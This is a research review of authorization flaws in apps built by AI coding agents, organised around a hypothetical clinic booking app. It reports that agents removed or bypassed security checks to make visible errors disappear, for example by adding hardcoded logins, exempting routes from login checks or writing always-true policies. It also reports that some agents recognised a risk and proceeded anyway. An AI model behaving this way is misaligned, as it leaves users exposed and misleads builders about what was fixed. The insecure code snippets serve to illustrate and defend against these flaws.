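Two of the researchers, both with security expertise, independently read the code behind each candidate vulnerability and examined the live site. They kept the 1,471 that both judged exploitable. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

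The live requests and the two reviewers make the individual findings fairly strong evidence. But the reviewers rejected only 42 of the 1,513 candidates, so either the agent had filtered them very well or its written reports influenced the reviewers.

The audit is weaker evidence about flaws it may have missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is from the same family as the models in Claude Code, which wrote many of the apps. A model that omits an owner check when it writes a function may also overlook the omission when it audits the function, which would make the count too low. GPT-5.3-Codex offers some protection against this bias, but Sonnet sorted its reports too, and the human reviewers judged only the candidates that Sonnet passed.

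Some of the clinic's rules might also be missing from its published code. If somebody writes a row-level security policy in Supabase's dashboard, it may not appear in the project on GitHub. An auditor who reads only the code could then wrongly suspect that a table is open. A request to the live site can correct that mistake.

### How much of this is client-side-only authorization

The paper does not count client-side-only authorization separately, and broken access control is a much wider category. It also includes cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

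The 261 access-control findings in server code (439 in the other version) show what the server failed to check, but not whether the client hid the action. In my-board-app, for example, the server recalculates trending hashtags for anyone who sends the right request, logged in or not, but the client may never have had a button for this. In PhantomOS, one function doesn't check which company a record belongs to, so one customer can tamper with another's data. If the screens show each company only its own records, as they probably do, this case fits the definition.

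The number of server findings isn't an upper limit either. In the version with the 85% threshold, 85 of the access-control findings were in client code, and some of those could be client-side-only authorization that the researchers classified by where the faulty decision was made. An accurate count would require reviewing each finding and checking what the app's screens hide.

The access-control findings were mostly serious. In the same version, the reviewers rated 468 of the 530 as critical or high.

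### Security rules that nobody stated

Two of the researchers read the code, commit history and nearby comments for each vulnerability and recorded why they thought it arose. They grouped these explanations into eight "failure modes". The explanations are judgements made in hindsight, although the researchers also replayed 15 of the cases in an experiment.

The most common failure was omitting a "hidden security rule", which a safe app needs but the user's request doesn't mention. Examples include scrambling passwords before storing them and enforcing checks on the server. The open hashtag function in my-board-app lacked such a rule, but its builder would have asked for a list of trending hashtags and seen one. Similarly, the clinic's owner asks for a Delete button that only administrators can see, and she gets it whether or not the server checks who is making the request.

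The researchers' sorting method may inflate this group. They could recognize a forgotten task from a "TODO" comment and a weakened check from the project's history. When a check is absent, the code may not show why, and "nobody stated the rule" is then the natural explanation. Deng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with insecure instructions from users. They found only 11 such cases and note that they could see an instruction only if it had survived in the project.

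### New checks that miss old code

The version with the 85% threshold puts 185 vulnerabilities down to changes that the agent made in one part of an app and not in others. The app whose agent left 11 older routes unprotected, FrameOps, is one of these. At the clinic, the same mistake might look like this:

```js
app.use("/api/v2", requireAdministrator, newAdminRoutes);

app.delete("/api/appointments/:id", deleteAppointment);   // older, no check
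app.post("/api/appointments/clear-day", clearDay);        // older, no check
```

Here the owner asked for protection and saw it work. The new pages block patients, and the old buttons work for administrators as before. She now has more reason to trust the app, but a patient can still delete appointments through the older routes.

An agent can also add a function without a check that the rest of the app already has. In PhantomOS, a function that tags many items at once omits the login check that similar functions perform. The same app lets every logged-in user into `/admin`, whatever their role. A builder who always logs in as an administrator wouldn't notice this.

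### Protection that was only meant for a demo

Another 237 vulnerabilities came from designs that were good enough to show somebody but not to protect anything. One of them closely resembles the clinic's flaw. An app called qart-nfc-production stores the user's details in the browser at login, including whether they are an administrator, and then relies on the stored copy for authorization. In the clinic's client, that would be something like this:

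```js
localStorage.setItem("user", JSON.stringify(user));   // isAdmin: false

const stored = JSON.parse(localStorage.getItem("user"));
if (stored.isAdmin) showAllAppointments();
```

This works correctly in a demo, but the patient can change the stored `false` to `true`. If the server has no check of its own, he can then see everyone's appointments.

Placeholder code can also have a misleading name. An app called fuyou has a function named `encrypt` that only converts login tokens to Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. A comment in the code marks this as being for a demo, but someone skimming the code could easily think the tokens are safe.

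### Checks that an agent weakened to clear an error

In 213 cases, the agent fixed a visible problem by removing or bypassing a security control. When the login service in an app called IPC wasn't working, the agent added a route that accepted a single hardcoded email address and password. In qart-nfc-production, the agent got uploads to work by adding the upload route to a list of routes that skip the login check.

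These builders probably saw an error, asked for a fix, and saw the error go away. At the clinic, for example, the owner might report that the appointment book is empty, and the agent might respond with an access policy that always evaluates to true. The appointments would then reappear, so the change would look like a fix.

A tester might find some of the audited faults by deliberately doing something wrong, such as typing a wrong password. The login route in qart-nfc-production gives any caller a valid session, whatever password they send. BoxCostPro, the app that signs people in by email address alone, has a similar fault, which the researchers classed among 102 tasks that agents had postponed and forgotten. The remaining failure modes account for only 88 vulnerabilities, most of which involved steps left to the user, such as keeping secret files out of a public project.

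### Other audits of AI-built apps

Smaller audits show how much the totals depend on what the auditors count. In *Vibe Coding in Practice* (not the collection of 518 first-hand descriptions with the same main title), Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) ran an AI security scanner on seven early-stage AI-built apps. It reported 970 issues, including missing authentication checks. None of the apps had more than about 6,000 lines, so the scanner reported at least 23 issues per 1,000 lines. Deng and colleagues confirmed 1.6 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in their smallest apps and 0.5 in apps of 2,000 to 20,000 lines.

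The seven apps could be worse than average, but most of the gap more likely exists because scanner reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues merged or discarded most of their scanner reports.

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) examined 12 web apps that Claude Code generated for the study, two from each of six descriptions. The study used code scanners, tools that probe a running app, and custom tests, and confirmed 75 of 85 candidate findings. Of those 75, 11 (15%) were broken access control, a much smaller share than in Deng and colleagues' audit.

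Much of this difference arises because Andročec counted 48 configuration problems, including missing security headers, while Deng and colleagues left out such problems unless somebody could exploit them. Without those 48, access control makes up 11 of his 27 findings, or 41%. With only 12 apps and one reviewer, neither percentage is a good estimate for apps in general.

His comparison of methods is more useful for the clinic. Tools that probe a running app can't determine its intended access rules, so he wrote scripts that tried, for example, to fetch one user's records while acting as another. He found the most severe vulnerability only through this manual testing.

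### Comparisons with code that people wrote

Deng and colleagues had no human-written apps to audit, so they used OWASP's figures as a baseline, reasoning that most of the data came from before vibe coding was widespread. OWASP reports broken access control in 3.74% of apps, while the audit found it in 75.5%, about 20 times the rate. This comparison is very weak. Unlike the OWASP apps, the audited apps went through four AI audits, attempts to exploit the live site and a review by two people, and a more thorough search finds more flaws. The two sets of apps also differ in age, purpose and size.

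Studies that directly compare AI with people have mostly used short pieces of code, and their results are mixed. Andročec cites two from 2023. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code. In a study by Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, GitHub Copilot was not consistently worse than human developers. Neither study tested whole apps.

SecurityWeek describes three tests by Theori, a security firm that sells an AI penetration tester, in which AI built one app from a careful specification, built another from a casual request, and changed an established app called Gnuboard7. The tests can show whether AI does better in some settings than in others, but not whether people would have done better, because AI took part in all three.

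*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The study ran Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, on each project before and after a commit and counted the new security findings. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.8 times as many findings per line of code as commits people wrote themselves.

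Developers choose which work to give an agent, so part of this difference may come from the type of code rather than from who wrote it. For the clinic's flaw, the choice of scanner is a more serious limitation. Semgrep found none of the 30 published access-control flaws that Duarte and colleagues tested it on, so an agent could leave out every permission check in an app without adding to Baumann and colleagues' count. The factor of 3.8 is therefore evidence about the kinds of flaw that Semgrep can detect, but very weak evidence about whether agents omit server checks more often than people do.

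## Experiments on how the request is worded

The clinic's owner doesn't think about requests and servers, so she would probably state her rule in terms of the screen, as "only administrators should see the Delete button". A coding agent can do exactly what that sentence says and still let the server accept delete requests from other users.

### Two readings of the same sentence

Read literally, the sentence is about a button, so the agent can satisfy it by changing only the client, where it wraps the Delete button in the condition `user.role === "administrator"`.

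The sentence can also be a loose way of saying who may delete appointments. An agent that reads it this way hides the button and also adds the role check to the server's delete function, so a patient's request gets a 403.

If the client queries the database directly, the server change is a policy on the appointments table instead.

The two readings are separate rules:

- visible(*u*, Delete button) holds only if *u* is an administrator.
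- permitted(*u*, delete, *a*) holds only if *u* is an administrator, for every appointment *a*.

Neither rule implies the other. If the agent enforces only the visibility rule, a patient can still delete appointment 4127 with a direct request. If it enforces only the permission rule, patients see a Delete button that gives them an error.

### Is the literal version a mistake?

An agent that only hides the button does what the owner typed, and sometimes that is all the owner wants. Suppose another clinic lets patients cancel through a link in their reminder email that uses the same delete function as the app. Patients keep tapping Delete in the app by accident, so the owner asks the agent to show the button only to administrators. If the agent also added a role check on the server, it would break every cancellation link.

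The server may also have the right check already, in which case hiding the button is enough. An agent that adds a server rule for every remark about a screen will sometimes lock out people who should have access. Overly strict database policies were a common cause of failure among the apps that models built for Vibe Code Bench.

But a programmer hired by the clinic would add a check on the server as well as restricting the button. She would know that deleting an appointment can't be undone and that a clinic has no reason to let patients delete each other's. She would also know that people soon complain about an unwanted check but don't notice a missing one.

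Taking the request literally and only hiding the button is a mistake if the owner wants to prevent other people from performing the action. That is nearly always the reason when the button deletes records, changes prices or assigns roles, but often not when the owner is tidying a crowded screen. An agent that can't tell which reason applies can ask, or at least tell the owner that the server still accepts deletions from patients.

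### Replaying 70 old flaws

Deng and colleagues tested whether a different request would have prevented flaws that agents had actually written. They kept the vulnerabilities from their audit for which they could recover the earlier code, reconstruct the task and judge the result clearly. They then randomly chose 70 of these, spread over seven of their eight failure modes. They left out the eighth, hallucinated code, which is hard to reproduce.

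For each of the 70 cases, the researchers restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent for the same feature and checked by hand whether the result had the same or a similar flaw. If the clinic's delete function had been one of the cases, they would have restored the app without it, asked for a way to delete appointments, and checked whether patients could use the new function.

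The baseline was a short request like one a non-expert would write. The agent was GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, in its default harness (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions). Each of the other seven conditions changed one thing, and no request mentioned the flaw. Three runs for each of the 70 flaws in each of the eight conditions made 1,680 runs in total.

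| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Request adds that the code should be "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Agent has a security-hardening skill, a set of reusable security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
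| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Adding a few words about production to the request cut the rate by more than half, about as much as the security skill did. Asking for tidy code or a self-review made hardly any difference. The weakest model did much worse than the middle one, but the strongest did no better than the middle one, so switching to it was not a substitute for improving the request.

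The detailed technical request nearly doubled the rate. After reading records of what the agents did, Deng and colleagues concluded that detailed instructions made the agents follow the request more literally and left less room for their own judgement about security. If so, an owner who describes every button might get those buttons without any server-side authorization checks.

Another explanation is that the technical details led the agent toward an insecure design. A request to keep the user's role in local storage, for example, also determines where the app will look for it. The paper describes each request in a few words but doesn't print the full texts, so a reader can't tell how much of the increase came from such details. The effect of the production phrase is easier to interpret because the researchers added it to an otherwise unchanged request.

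### How many flaws lie behind each percentage

The overall figures rest on 70 flaws, but the figures for individual failure modes rest on far fewer:

| Why the original flaw arose | Flaws | Baseline | "Ready for production" | Security skill | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the security rule | 22 | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) | 24 of 66 (36.4%) |
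| The design was meant for a demo | 14 | 13 of 42 (31.0%) | 5 of 42 (11.9%) | 5 of 42 (11.9%) | 23 of 42 (54.8%) |
| A change missed other parts of the app | 10 | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 9 of 30 (30.0%) |
| A fix weakened a security control | 9 | 13 of 27 (48.1%) | 7 of 27 (25.9%) | 7 of 27 (25.9%) | 15 of 27 (55.6%) |
| The agent postponed a task and forgot it | 7 | 6 of 21 (28.6%) | 3 of 21 (14.3%) | 6 of 21 (28.6%) | 11 of 21 (52.4%) |
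| The user's instructions were insecure | 4 | 1 of 12 (8.3%) | 3 of 12 (25.0%) | 0 of 12 (0%) | 7 of 12 (58.3%) |
| The app left a security step to the user | 4 | 1 of 12 (8.3%) | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0 of 12 (0%) | 7 of 12 (58.3%) |

The clinic's flaw would probably belong in the top row, where the production phrase cut the rate from 24.2% to 6.1%. Asking for tidy code or a self-review did not change the rate.

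The 66 runs in each cell of that row come from only 22 flaws, and the three runs of a task tend to have the same result. Across the whole experiment, all three agreed in 78% of cases. The 16 baseline failures could therefore come from as few as six flaws, and the 4 production failures from as few as two.

If we cautiously treat the three runs of each flaw as a single observation, the overall drop of 14.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the production phrase very probably helps. The drop of 18 points for unstated rules has a margin of about 20, so it is weak evidence on its own. The production phrase also appears to make insecure instructions worse, but that result is a difference of two runs from four flaws.

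Not all of the 70 flaws the researchers replayed were authorization flaws. The audit also found leaked secrets and injected scripts, and the paper doesn't report how many of each kind were among the 70. Broken access control made up 29% of the vulnerabilities in this version of the audit. At the same proportion, about 20 of the 70 would be access control flaws, and only some of those would involve a hidden button.

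The mix of causes also differs from the audit's. Unstated rules account for more than half of the audit's vulnerabilities but less than a third of the 70. This has little effect on the results. Weighting the seven rows by the audit's counts gives 25% for the baseline, 8% for the production phrase and 42% for the detailed request.

The experiment supports comparisons between conditions, but its percentages don't estimate how likely an agent is to write an insecure feature. The researchers chose tasks that had gone wrong before, which probably raises the rate. They also counted only the return of one particular flaw, so a run that avoided it could have introduced another without affecting the result. Even in the best condition, the flaw remained in about one run in nine, and in some of the failed runs the agent had recognized the risk and gone ahead anyway.

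### One sentence about an audit

Vanta, which sells compliance software, tried a different addition. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), three Claude models each wrote four programs from a plain request, then wrote them again from the same request plus one sentence. The added sentence said that the data was sensitive and that the software was subject to SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that hold customers' data, but it didn't name any particular protection.

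One of the programs accepted uploaded documents and stored each person's name and email address. Given the plain request, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote a download function that gave a document to anyone who requested it, without checking login or ownership. Opus 4.8 also created a URL that returned every stored name and email address. When the request included the extra sentence, neither model made these mistakes. The newer Claude Opus 5 did not write an open download function even when given the plain request.

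These are authorization flaws, so they are closer to the clinic's problem than much of what Deng and colleagues replayed. But Vanta generated each program only once and read the code without running it. It found none of the insecure acts on its original list in the first 16 programs, so it added new ones, including missing owner checks, after reading the code. The result shows that frontier models can omit an owner check when nobody mentions security. It is weak evidence of how often they do so or how reliably one sentence prevents it.

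The SOC 2 sentence and the production phrase both indicate that the software is for real use, without naming a check. Vanta suggests that a model may treat a request in an empty folder as a demonstration. That would explain why both additions help, but neither experiment tested it.

### Repeated security prompts for login code

Asking a coding tool to make an app "production-ready" is not enough to get every protection. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had five combinations of coding tool and model build a small website with registration, login and a page for logged-in users. Every request included the words "Make it production-ready", even the one meant to imitate a beginner.

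They compared four ways of asking:

- The basic prompt described the site and didn't mention security.
- The secure prompt was the same text with the word "secure" added.
- The NIST prompt also included a long list of rules from the login guidance of NIST, the US standards agency.
- In the reprompting condition, the researchers gave the model the list again along with its earlier code. They told it to say which rules it had met fully, partly or not at all, and then to fix the code.

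The researchers then inspected the code against a checklist and attacked the running sites. Over the full checklist, the word "secure" raised scores slightly and inconsistently, the NIST prompt raised them clearly, and reprompting scored highest. For example, none of the five set-ups included account lockout, which blocks an account after repeated wrong passwords, after the basic prompt. One included it after the secure prompt, four after the NIST prompt, and all five after reprompting.

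This doesn't contradict the replay experiment. An agent whose request includes the word "production" may add the protections it usually associates with that word and still leave out account lockout. Since every request for the site contained the phrase, the study can't show how much worse the code would have been without it.

In the replay experiment, asking the agent to "review your changes" barely helped, whereas the review used by Singh and colleagues came with a list of rules and helped a good deal. Perhaps an agent needs something specific to check its code against, but their study did not test this properly because it had no second pass without the list.

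Singh and colleagues conclude that repeated self-auditing is "strictly required" for comprehensive security, but that claim is too strong for their evidence. They report one result for each set-up and prompt, and the models were given many of the rules on which they were later graded. The checklist also covers passwords, sessions and other parts of authentication, but not whether one user can act on another user's records, so a clinic's site could pass every item and still let any patient delete appointment 4127.

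### Security reminders on BaxBench

*BaxBench* (2025) is an older test of security reminders. A model writes a server program from a specification, and the benchmark runs ordinary tests and real attacks against it. At first, the best model produced working code for 62% of tasks, and on average, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

Models have improved since then. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports results for a model on the benchmark's 28 scenarios. Without a security reminder, the model wrote 17 programs that worked and withstood every attack. With a reminder written to match the tests, it wrote 23. Few people could write that reminder for their own app, because they would need to know the attacks in advance.

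*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that a vaguer reminder, to follow security best practices, also substantially improved server programs written by GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also wrote more secure programs when the existing code was secure and less secure ones when it was insecure. At the clinic, the same sentence about the Delete button might therefore produce a server check if the project's other functions have one, and only a hidden button if they don't.

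These results aren't direct evidence about that sentence, because every BaxBench task is described as a server API. There is no screen, so an agent can't satisfy the request by hiding something on it.

### Letting the agent ask

The agent could resolve the ambiguity by asking, "Should I stop patients from deleting appointments, or only hide the button?" The clinic's owner could answer without knowing anything about servers.

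In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such questions help. They built 100 tasks from freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and could question another AI model, which played the client and had the full requirements. When the agent had no more questions, it wrote the software without further help. The agent passed a task only if its software passed every test.

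The researchers ran two of the models under three conditions:

| Model | No contact with the client | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Letting the models ask questions made a very large difference but did not uncover everything. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the study, passed 67% of tasks when it could ask questions.

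The tests run the software in a fixed way, so an agent that has never spoken to the client may not know what input and output format they expect. Some of the increase from 6% to 49% probably comes from learning these details rather than business rules like the clinic's.

Li and colleagues told the agents to clarify the requirements, so the study measures how well agents ask questions when told to, not whether they would ask about a Delete button unprompted. The main results also don't separate permissions from other requirements. The simulated client answered only within the scope of each question, so an agent that never asked about deletion might never be told the rule.

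Each model also explained some requirements correctly but wrote code that failed the tests for them. This happened with 6% to 8% of all requirements. An agent could ask the clinic's owner the right question, understand that patients must not delete appointments, and still write a server that lets them.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares a request about the screen with one about the action for the same permission. Deng and colleagues came closest with their detailed request, but it differed from the baseline in many ways.

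A direct test would give the agent the same app three times. At the start, every logged-in user can see the Delete button, and the server accepts a deletion from any of them. Only the request changes:

| Wording | Request |
|---|---|
| Interface | Only administrators should see the Delete button. |
| Action | Only administrators should be able to delete appointments. |
| Server | The server must refuse to delete an appointment unless the caller is an administrator. |

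After each run, the researchers would log in as a patient to check whether the button is gone, then run the clinic's direct-request test twice, once with a patient's token and once without a token. The main result would be the share of runs in which the button is gone but the request with the patient's token still works.

The experiment would need to test many permissions from different apps, such as changing a price or reading staff notes, with several runs of each. Because runs testing the same permission tend to give similar results, precision would depend mainly on the number of permissions. If the difference between two wordings had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across permissions, testing 60 permissions would give a margin of error of about 10 points. That standard deviation is a guess that a small trial could replace with a measured value.

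The researchers should also vary the surrounding code, since it affects what agents write. They should include cases where the literal reading of the request is right, such as the clinic with cancellation links in its emails, because otherwise an agent that added a role check to everything would get a perfect score.

If the interface wording left many more servers unprotected than the action wording, the agent's literal reading of requests would be a cause of the flaw, and builders could avoid much of it by phrasing their requests differently. If both wordings left the same number unprotected, the wording would matter less than the agent's tendency to omit the server check. The server wording would show whether the agent can write the check when asked for it explicitly.

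The detailed-request result gives some reason to expect the interface wording to do worse, but doesn't show how much worse. Even without knowing this, the clinic's owner can protect herself by typing all three sentences, though she would still need a direct-request test to check whether the agent followed them.

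## Permission tables as specifications for coding agents

The three sentences about the Delete button cover only one action. People also read, book and change appointments, and if nobody tells the agent who may do each of these, it has to decide for itself. An access-control matrix is a table showing, for each kind of caller, record and action, whether the server should allow the request. The clinic's owner can use one to make these decisions herself instead of leaving them to the agent.

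### Lampson's access matrix

In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) wanted one model for the many unrelated protection mechanisms of the time, such as memory protection, file directories and login passwords. He remarked that a system with no protection can seem complete to friendly users who never make mistakes, which is also why the clinic's app looks complete in a demo.

His matrix has a row for each domain, which is a context with its own powers, such as one user's account. It has a column for each object that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists what the domain may do to the object. In his example, domain 1 owns file 1, can read and write it, and has given domains 2 and 3 permission to read it.

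Most cells are empty, so storing the whole matrix would waste space. A system can instead keep a list of permissions with each domain or with each object. In the most general version of the per-object method, the object's owner supplies a procedure that takes the caller's name and returns that caller's permissions. The system supplies the name, so the caller can't forge it. A row-level security policy works in much the same way, with `auth.uid()` as the name.

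Graham and Denning's 1972 version of the model has eight rules for creating and deleting users and objects, and for reading, granting, deleting and transferring access rights.

### Sixteen cells for the clinic's appointments

In Lampson's layout, the clinic would need a row for every person and a column for every appointment. Nearly all of those cells follow from a few rules, so it is simpler to group callers by their relation to the appointment. With only one kind of record, the actions can then have a row each:

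| Action | Visitor | Patient named in the appointment | Another patient | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Create | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete | No | No | No | Yes |

In the "Create" row, the named patient books for himself, and "another patient" is somebody who tries to book in his name.

The table has 7 cells that allow an action and 9 that forbid one. The request "Only administrators should see the Delete button" covers the bottom row at most, and only if the agent takes it as a rule about deleting. The other 12 cells include 6 refusals the owner hasn't mentioned. One is that patients can't read each other's appointments, which she may think is too obvious to say.

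### From the table to database policies

If the clinic's client queries the database directly, four policies are enough for the whole table:

```sql
alter table appointments enable row level security;

create policy "Administrators: everything"
on appointments for all to authenticated
using (is_administrator())
with check (is_administrator());

create policy "Patients: read their own"
on appointments for select to authenticated
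using (patient_id = (select auth.uid()));

create policy "Patients: book for themselves"
on appointments for insert to authenticated
with check (patient_id = (select auth.uid()));

create policy "Patients: change their own"
on appointments for update to authenticated
using (patient_id = (select auth.uid()))
with check (patient_id = (select auth.uid()));
```

The function `is_administrator()` looks up the caller in the `staff` table. A `using` condition tests the existing row, and a `with check` condition tests the row that the request would produce. A patient therefore can't change his appointment to name somebody else.

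The nine refusals are harder to find in this code than the seven permissions. Three happen because a condition is false when another patient tries to read, create or change the record. The other six happen because no policy applies to visitors and none lets patients delete. A reviewer has to notice that these policies are missing, and a later edit can undo the refusals, because Postgres carries out a request if any one ordinary policy permits it.

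Postgres also has restrictive policies, which must hold in addition to the ordinary ones. The clinic can use one to write a refusal down:

```sql
create policy "Nobody else may delete"
on appointments as restrictive for delete
using (is_administrator());
```

With this in place, the careless booking-page policy that opened the whole table to visitors would still not have let them delete anything.

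### One direct request per cell

The same table gives 16 direct-request tests. A programmer can enter it as data and loop over the cells:

```js
const table = {
  read:   { visitor: false, named: true,  other: false, admin: true },
  create: { visitor: false, named: true,  other: false, admin: true },
  change: { visitor: false, named: true,  other: false, admin: true },
  delete: { visitor: false, named: false, other: false, admin: true },
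};

for (const [action, row] of Object.entries(table)) {
  for (const [caller, allowed] of Object.entries(row)) {
    test(`${action} by ${caller}`, async () => {
      await resetTestData();                      // 4127 is back as it was
      const reply = await send(action, caller);   // no screen involved
      expect(await tookEffect(action, reply)).toBe(allowed);
    });
  }
}
```

The function `send` makes the request with that caller's token, or with no token for the visitor. For a read, `tookEffect` checks whether the reply contains the appointment. For the other three actions, it queries the test database with the secret key instead of relying on the reply's status code.

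Different mistakes on the server produce different results:

| Settings on the appointments table | Allowed cells that pass (of 7) | Forbidden cells that pass (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | 7 | 0 |
| On, no policies | 0 | 9 |
| Any logged-in user may do anything | 7 | 4 |
| Only administrators may delete, everything else open to everyone | 7 | 3 |
| The four policies above, plus the careless booking-page policy | 7 | 5 |
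| The four policies above | 7 | 9 |

A click-through test of a client with complete gating never sends a forbidden request, so it can cover only the cells in the middle column. It gives the same result for five of the six settings. The allowed cells still need testing, because the second setting passes the tests for all nine forbidden cells but makes the app useless.

### Rules that don't fit into a yes or no

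Real clinics have rules that this table can't hold. Suppose patients may change an appointment only until 24 hours before it starts. The cell then needs a condition, which goes into the `using` line of the policy:

```sql
using (patient_id = (select auth.uid())
       and starts_at > now() + interval '24 hours')
```

This cell now needs two tests, one with an appointment 25 hours away, which the patient can change, and one with an appointment 23 hours away, which he can't. The owner also has to decide whether the patient may move next week's appointment to this afternoon. That rule would go into the `with check` line.

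A "Change" row can also be too broad because it covers every field. If each appointment has a `status` column, a patient who may change his appointment can set the status to "cancelled". This is almost what the "Delete" row forbids, yet all 16 tests still pass. Splitting "Change" into rows such as "change the time" and "change the status", and enforcing them with column permissions or a server function, solves the problem.

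A fixed table also leaves out delegation, such as a mother managing her son's appointments. Lampson's matrix can change while the system runs. A domain that owns an object can give others access to it, and a copy flag determines whether a recipient may pass a permission on. This flexibility makes the model more realistic but harder to reason about. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that in general no algorithm can decide whether a user could ever acquire a particular right, although one can in restricted cases.

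The clinic can stay within an easy case by giving `staff` its own table, where only administrators can add or change rows. A patient can then become an administrator only if an existing administrator promotes them.

Finally, the agent may add a `messages` table next month, and the matrix has no rows for it. The specification needs a line saying that the server refuses anything the matrix doesn't list. This query finds tables that break the rule in the simplest way:

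```sql
select tablename from pg_tables
where schemaname = 'public' and not rowsecurity;
```

It should return nothing. A stricter test would also fail whenever the database contains a table that is missing from the matrix.

### How well models translate written rules

A complete table only helps if the agent can turn it into code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested a closely related task, translating single sentences into Rego. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a program that makes allow-or-deny decisions for other software. "Patients may read their own appointments" would become something like this:

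```rego
allow if {
  input.subject.role == "patient"
  input.action == "read"
  input.resource.type == "appointment"
  input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
}
```

The last condition is the owner check.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy took 372 sentences from an existing collection and gave them to Claude in two ways. The plain method used one prompt that asked for valid Rego with refusal as the default. The structured method works in steps:

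1. The model decides whether the text states an access rule and splits it if there are several. "Nurses may read prescriptions but not change them" becomes two rules.
2. It breaks each rule into decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose.
3. A program checks these parts against a list of the organization's own terms and stops if the subject, action or resource is missing.
4. The model writes the Rego, using only field names and values from that list.
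5. Ordinary tools check the code, and the model gets up to three rounds to fix what they report.
6. Another check looks for phrases such as "their own" or "pending" in the original sentence and sends the code back if it lacks a matching condition.
7. The system generates tests with an example that the rule should allow and one that it should refuse.

The structured method produced a policy that passed every check for 50.3% of the sentences, against 15.3% for the plain prompt. Most of that gap has little to do with the quality of the code. The plain prompt produced Rego for only 77 sentences, and about 117 of the structured method's 130 extra successes come from the other 295. The comparison on the 77 shared sentences is more informative:

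| Result on the 77 shared sentences | Plain prompt | Structured method |
|---|---|---|
| Policy passes all checks | 57 (74.0%) | 70 (90.9%) |
| Explicit deny rule where the sentence forbids something | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Owner condition where the sentence needs one | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status condition where the sentence needs one | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy report that with the plain prompt, 62.5% of deny policies (five of eight) were wrong and 60% of ownership conditions (three of five) were missing. These samples are too small for either percentage to be a reliable estimate.

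The deny figure also overstates the danger. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy count a policy as wrong if it refuses by default but contains no explicit deny rule. The clinic's four policies have no explicit deny rule for six cells, but the server still refuses them by default. A missing deny rule matters when another policy allows the same action, or when the app checks only the `deny` result. Dropping the ownership conditions is more worrying because it lets the wrong people in however the policies and app are set up.

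Step 6 of the structured method checks specifically for ownership and status conditions, but not for "during business hours", so the method's perfect scores on ownership and status are less impressive than they look. The plain prompt also lacked the list of terms, the error messages and the phrase check, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from splitting rules into parts.

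### Valid policies that make the wrong decision

A policy can pass its language's checker and still let the wrong person in; for example, a policy that allows every request is valid. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured policies' validity separately from their access decisions on 228 GitHub projects, each using one of three policy languages (Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego).

The system collects passages about permissions from a project's code, comments and documentation instead of starting from a table. A model writes a policy from these passages without seeing the developers' own policy. If the policy language's checker rejects the model's policy, the model gets the error message and tries again. A model from a different company then uses the same passages to write test requests, each with an expected decision. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the policies, and GPT-5.4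 and GLM-5.2 wrote the tests.

| Language | Valid after repair | Decisions that match the tests | Conditions behind each test decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 81.9% of tests need none or one |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 36.6% need six or more |
| Rego | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 35.8% need six or more |

These models can therefore almost always produce a valid policy if they are given the error messages. In a smaller trial, the model repaired 49 of 51 invalid policies when given the messages, and none when given three correct policies from other projects instead.

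Mostofa and colleagues attribute the lower agreement for Cedar and Rego to the number of conditions that a decision combines. This is plausible. Deleting an appointment depends only on the caller's role, whereas the 24-hour rule for changes involves a login, an owner check and a time limit. But they compared languages, which also differ in other ways. Cedar and Rego have almost the same share of tests with six or more conditions, yet Rego's agreement is several points lower. Sorting the tests within each language by number of conditions would be a better test of the explanation.

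Test scores are also an imperfect measure of whether a policy is correct. Two reviewers checked a sample of 390 tests and found 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct, depending on the language, so some mismatches come from errors in the tests. Each set of tests exercised only about half to three quarters of a policy's rules, relations or lines, and an error in the rest would not have lowered the score. The clinic's 16 tests cover the whole plain table, but they would leave a gap if somebody added a condition without adding a test.

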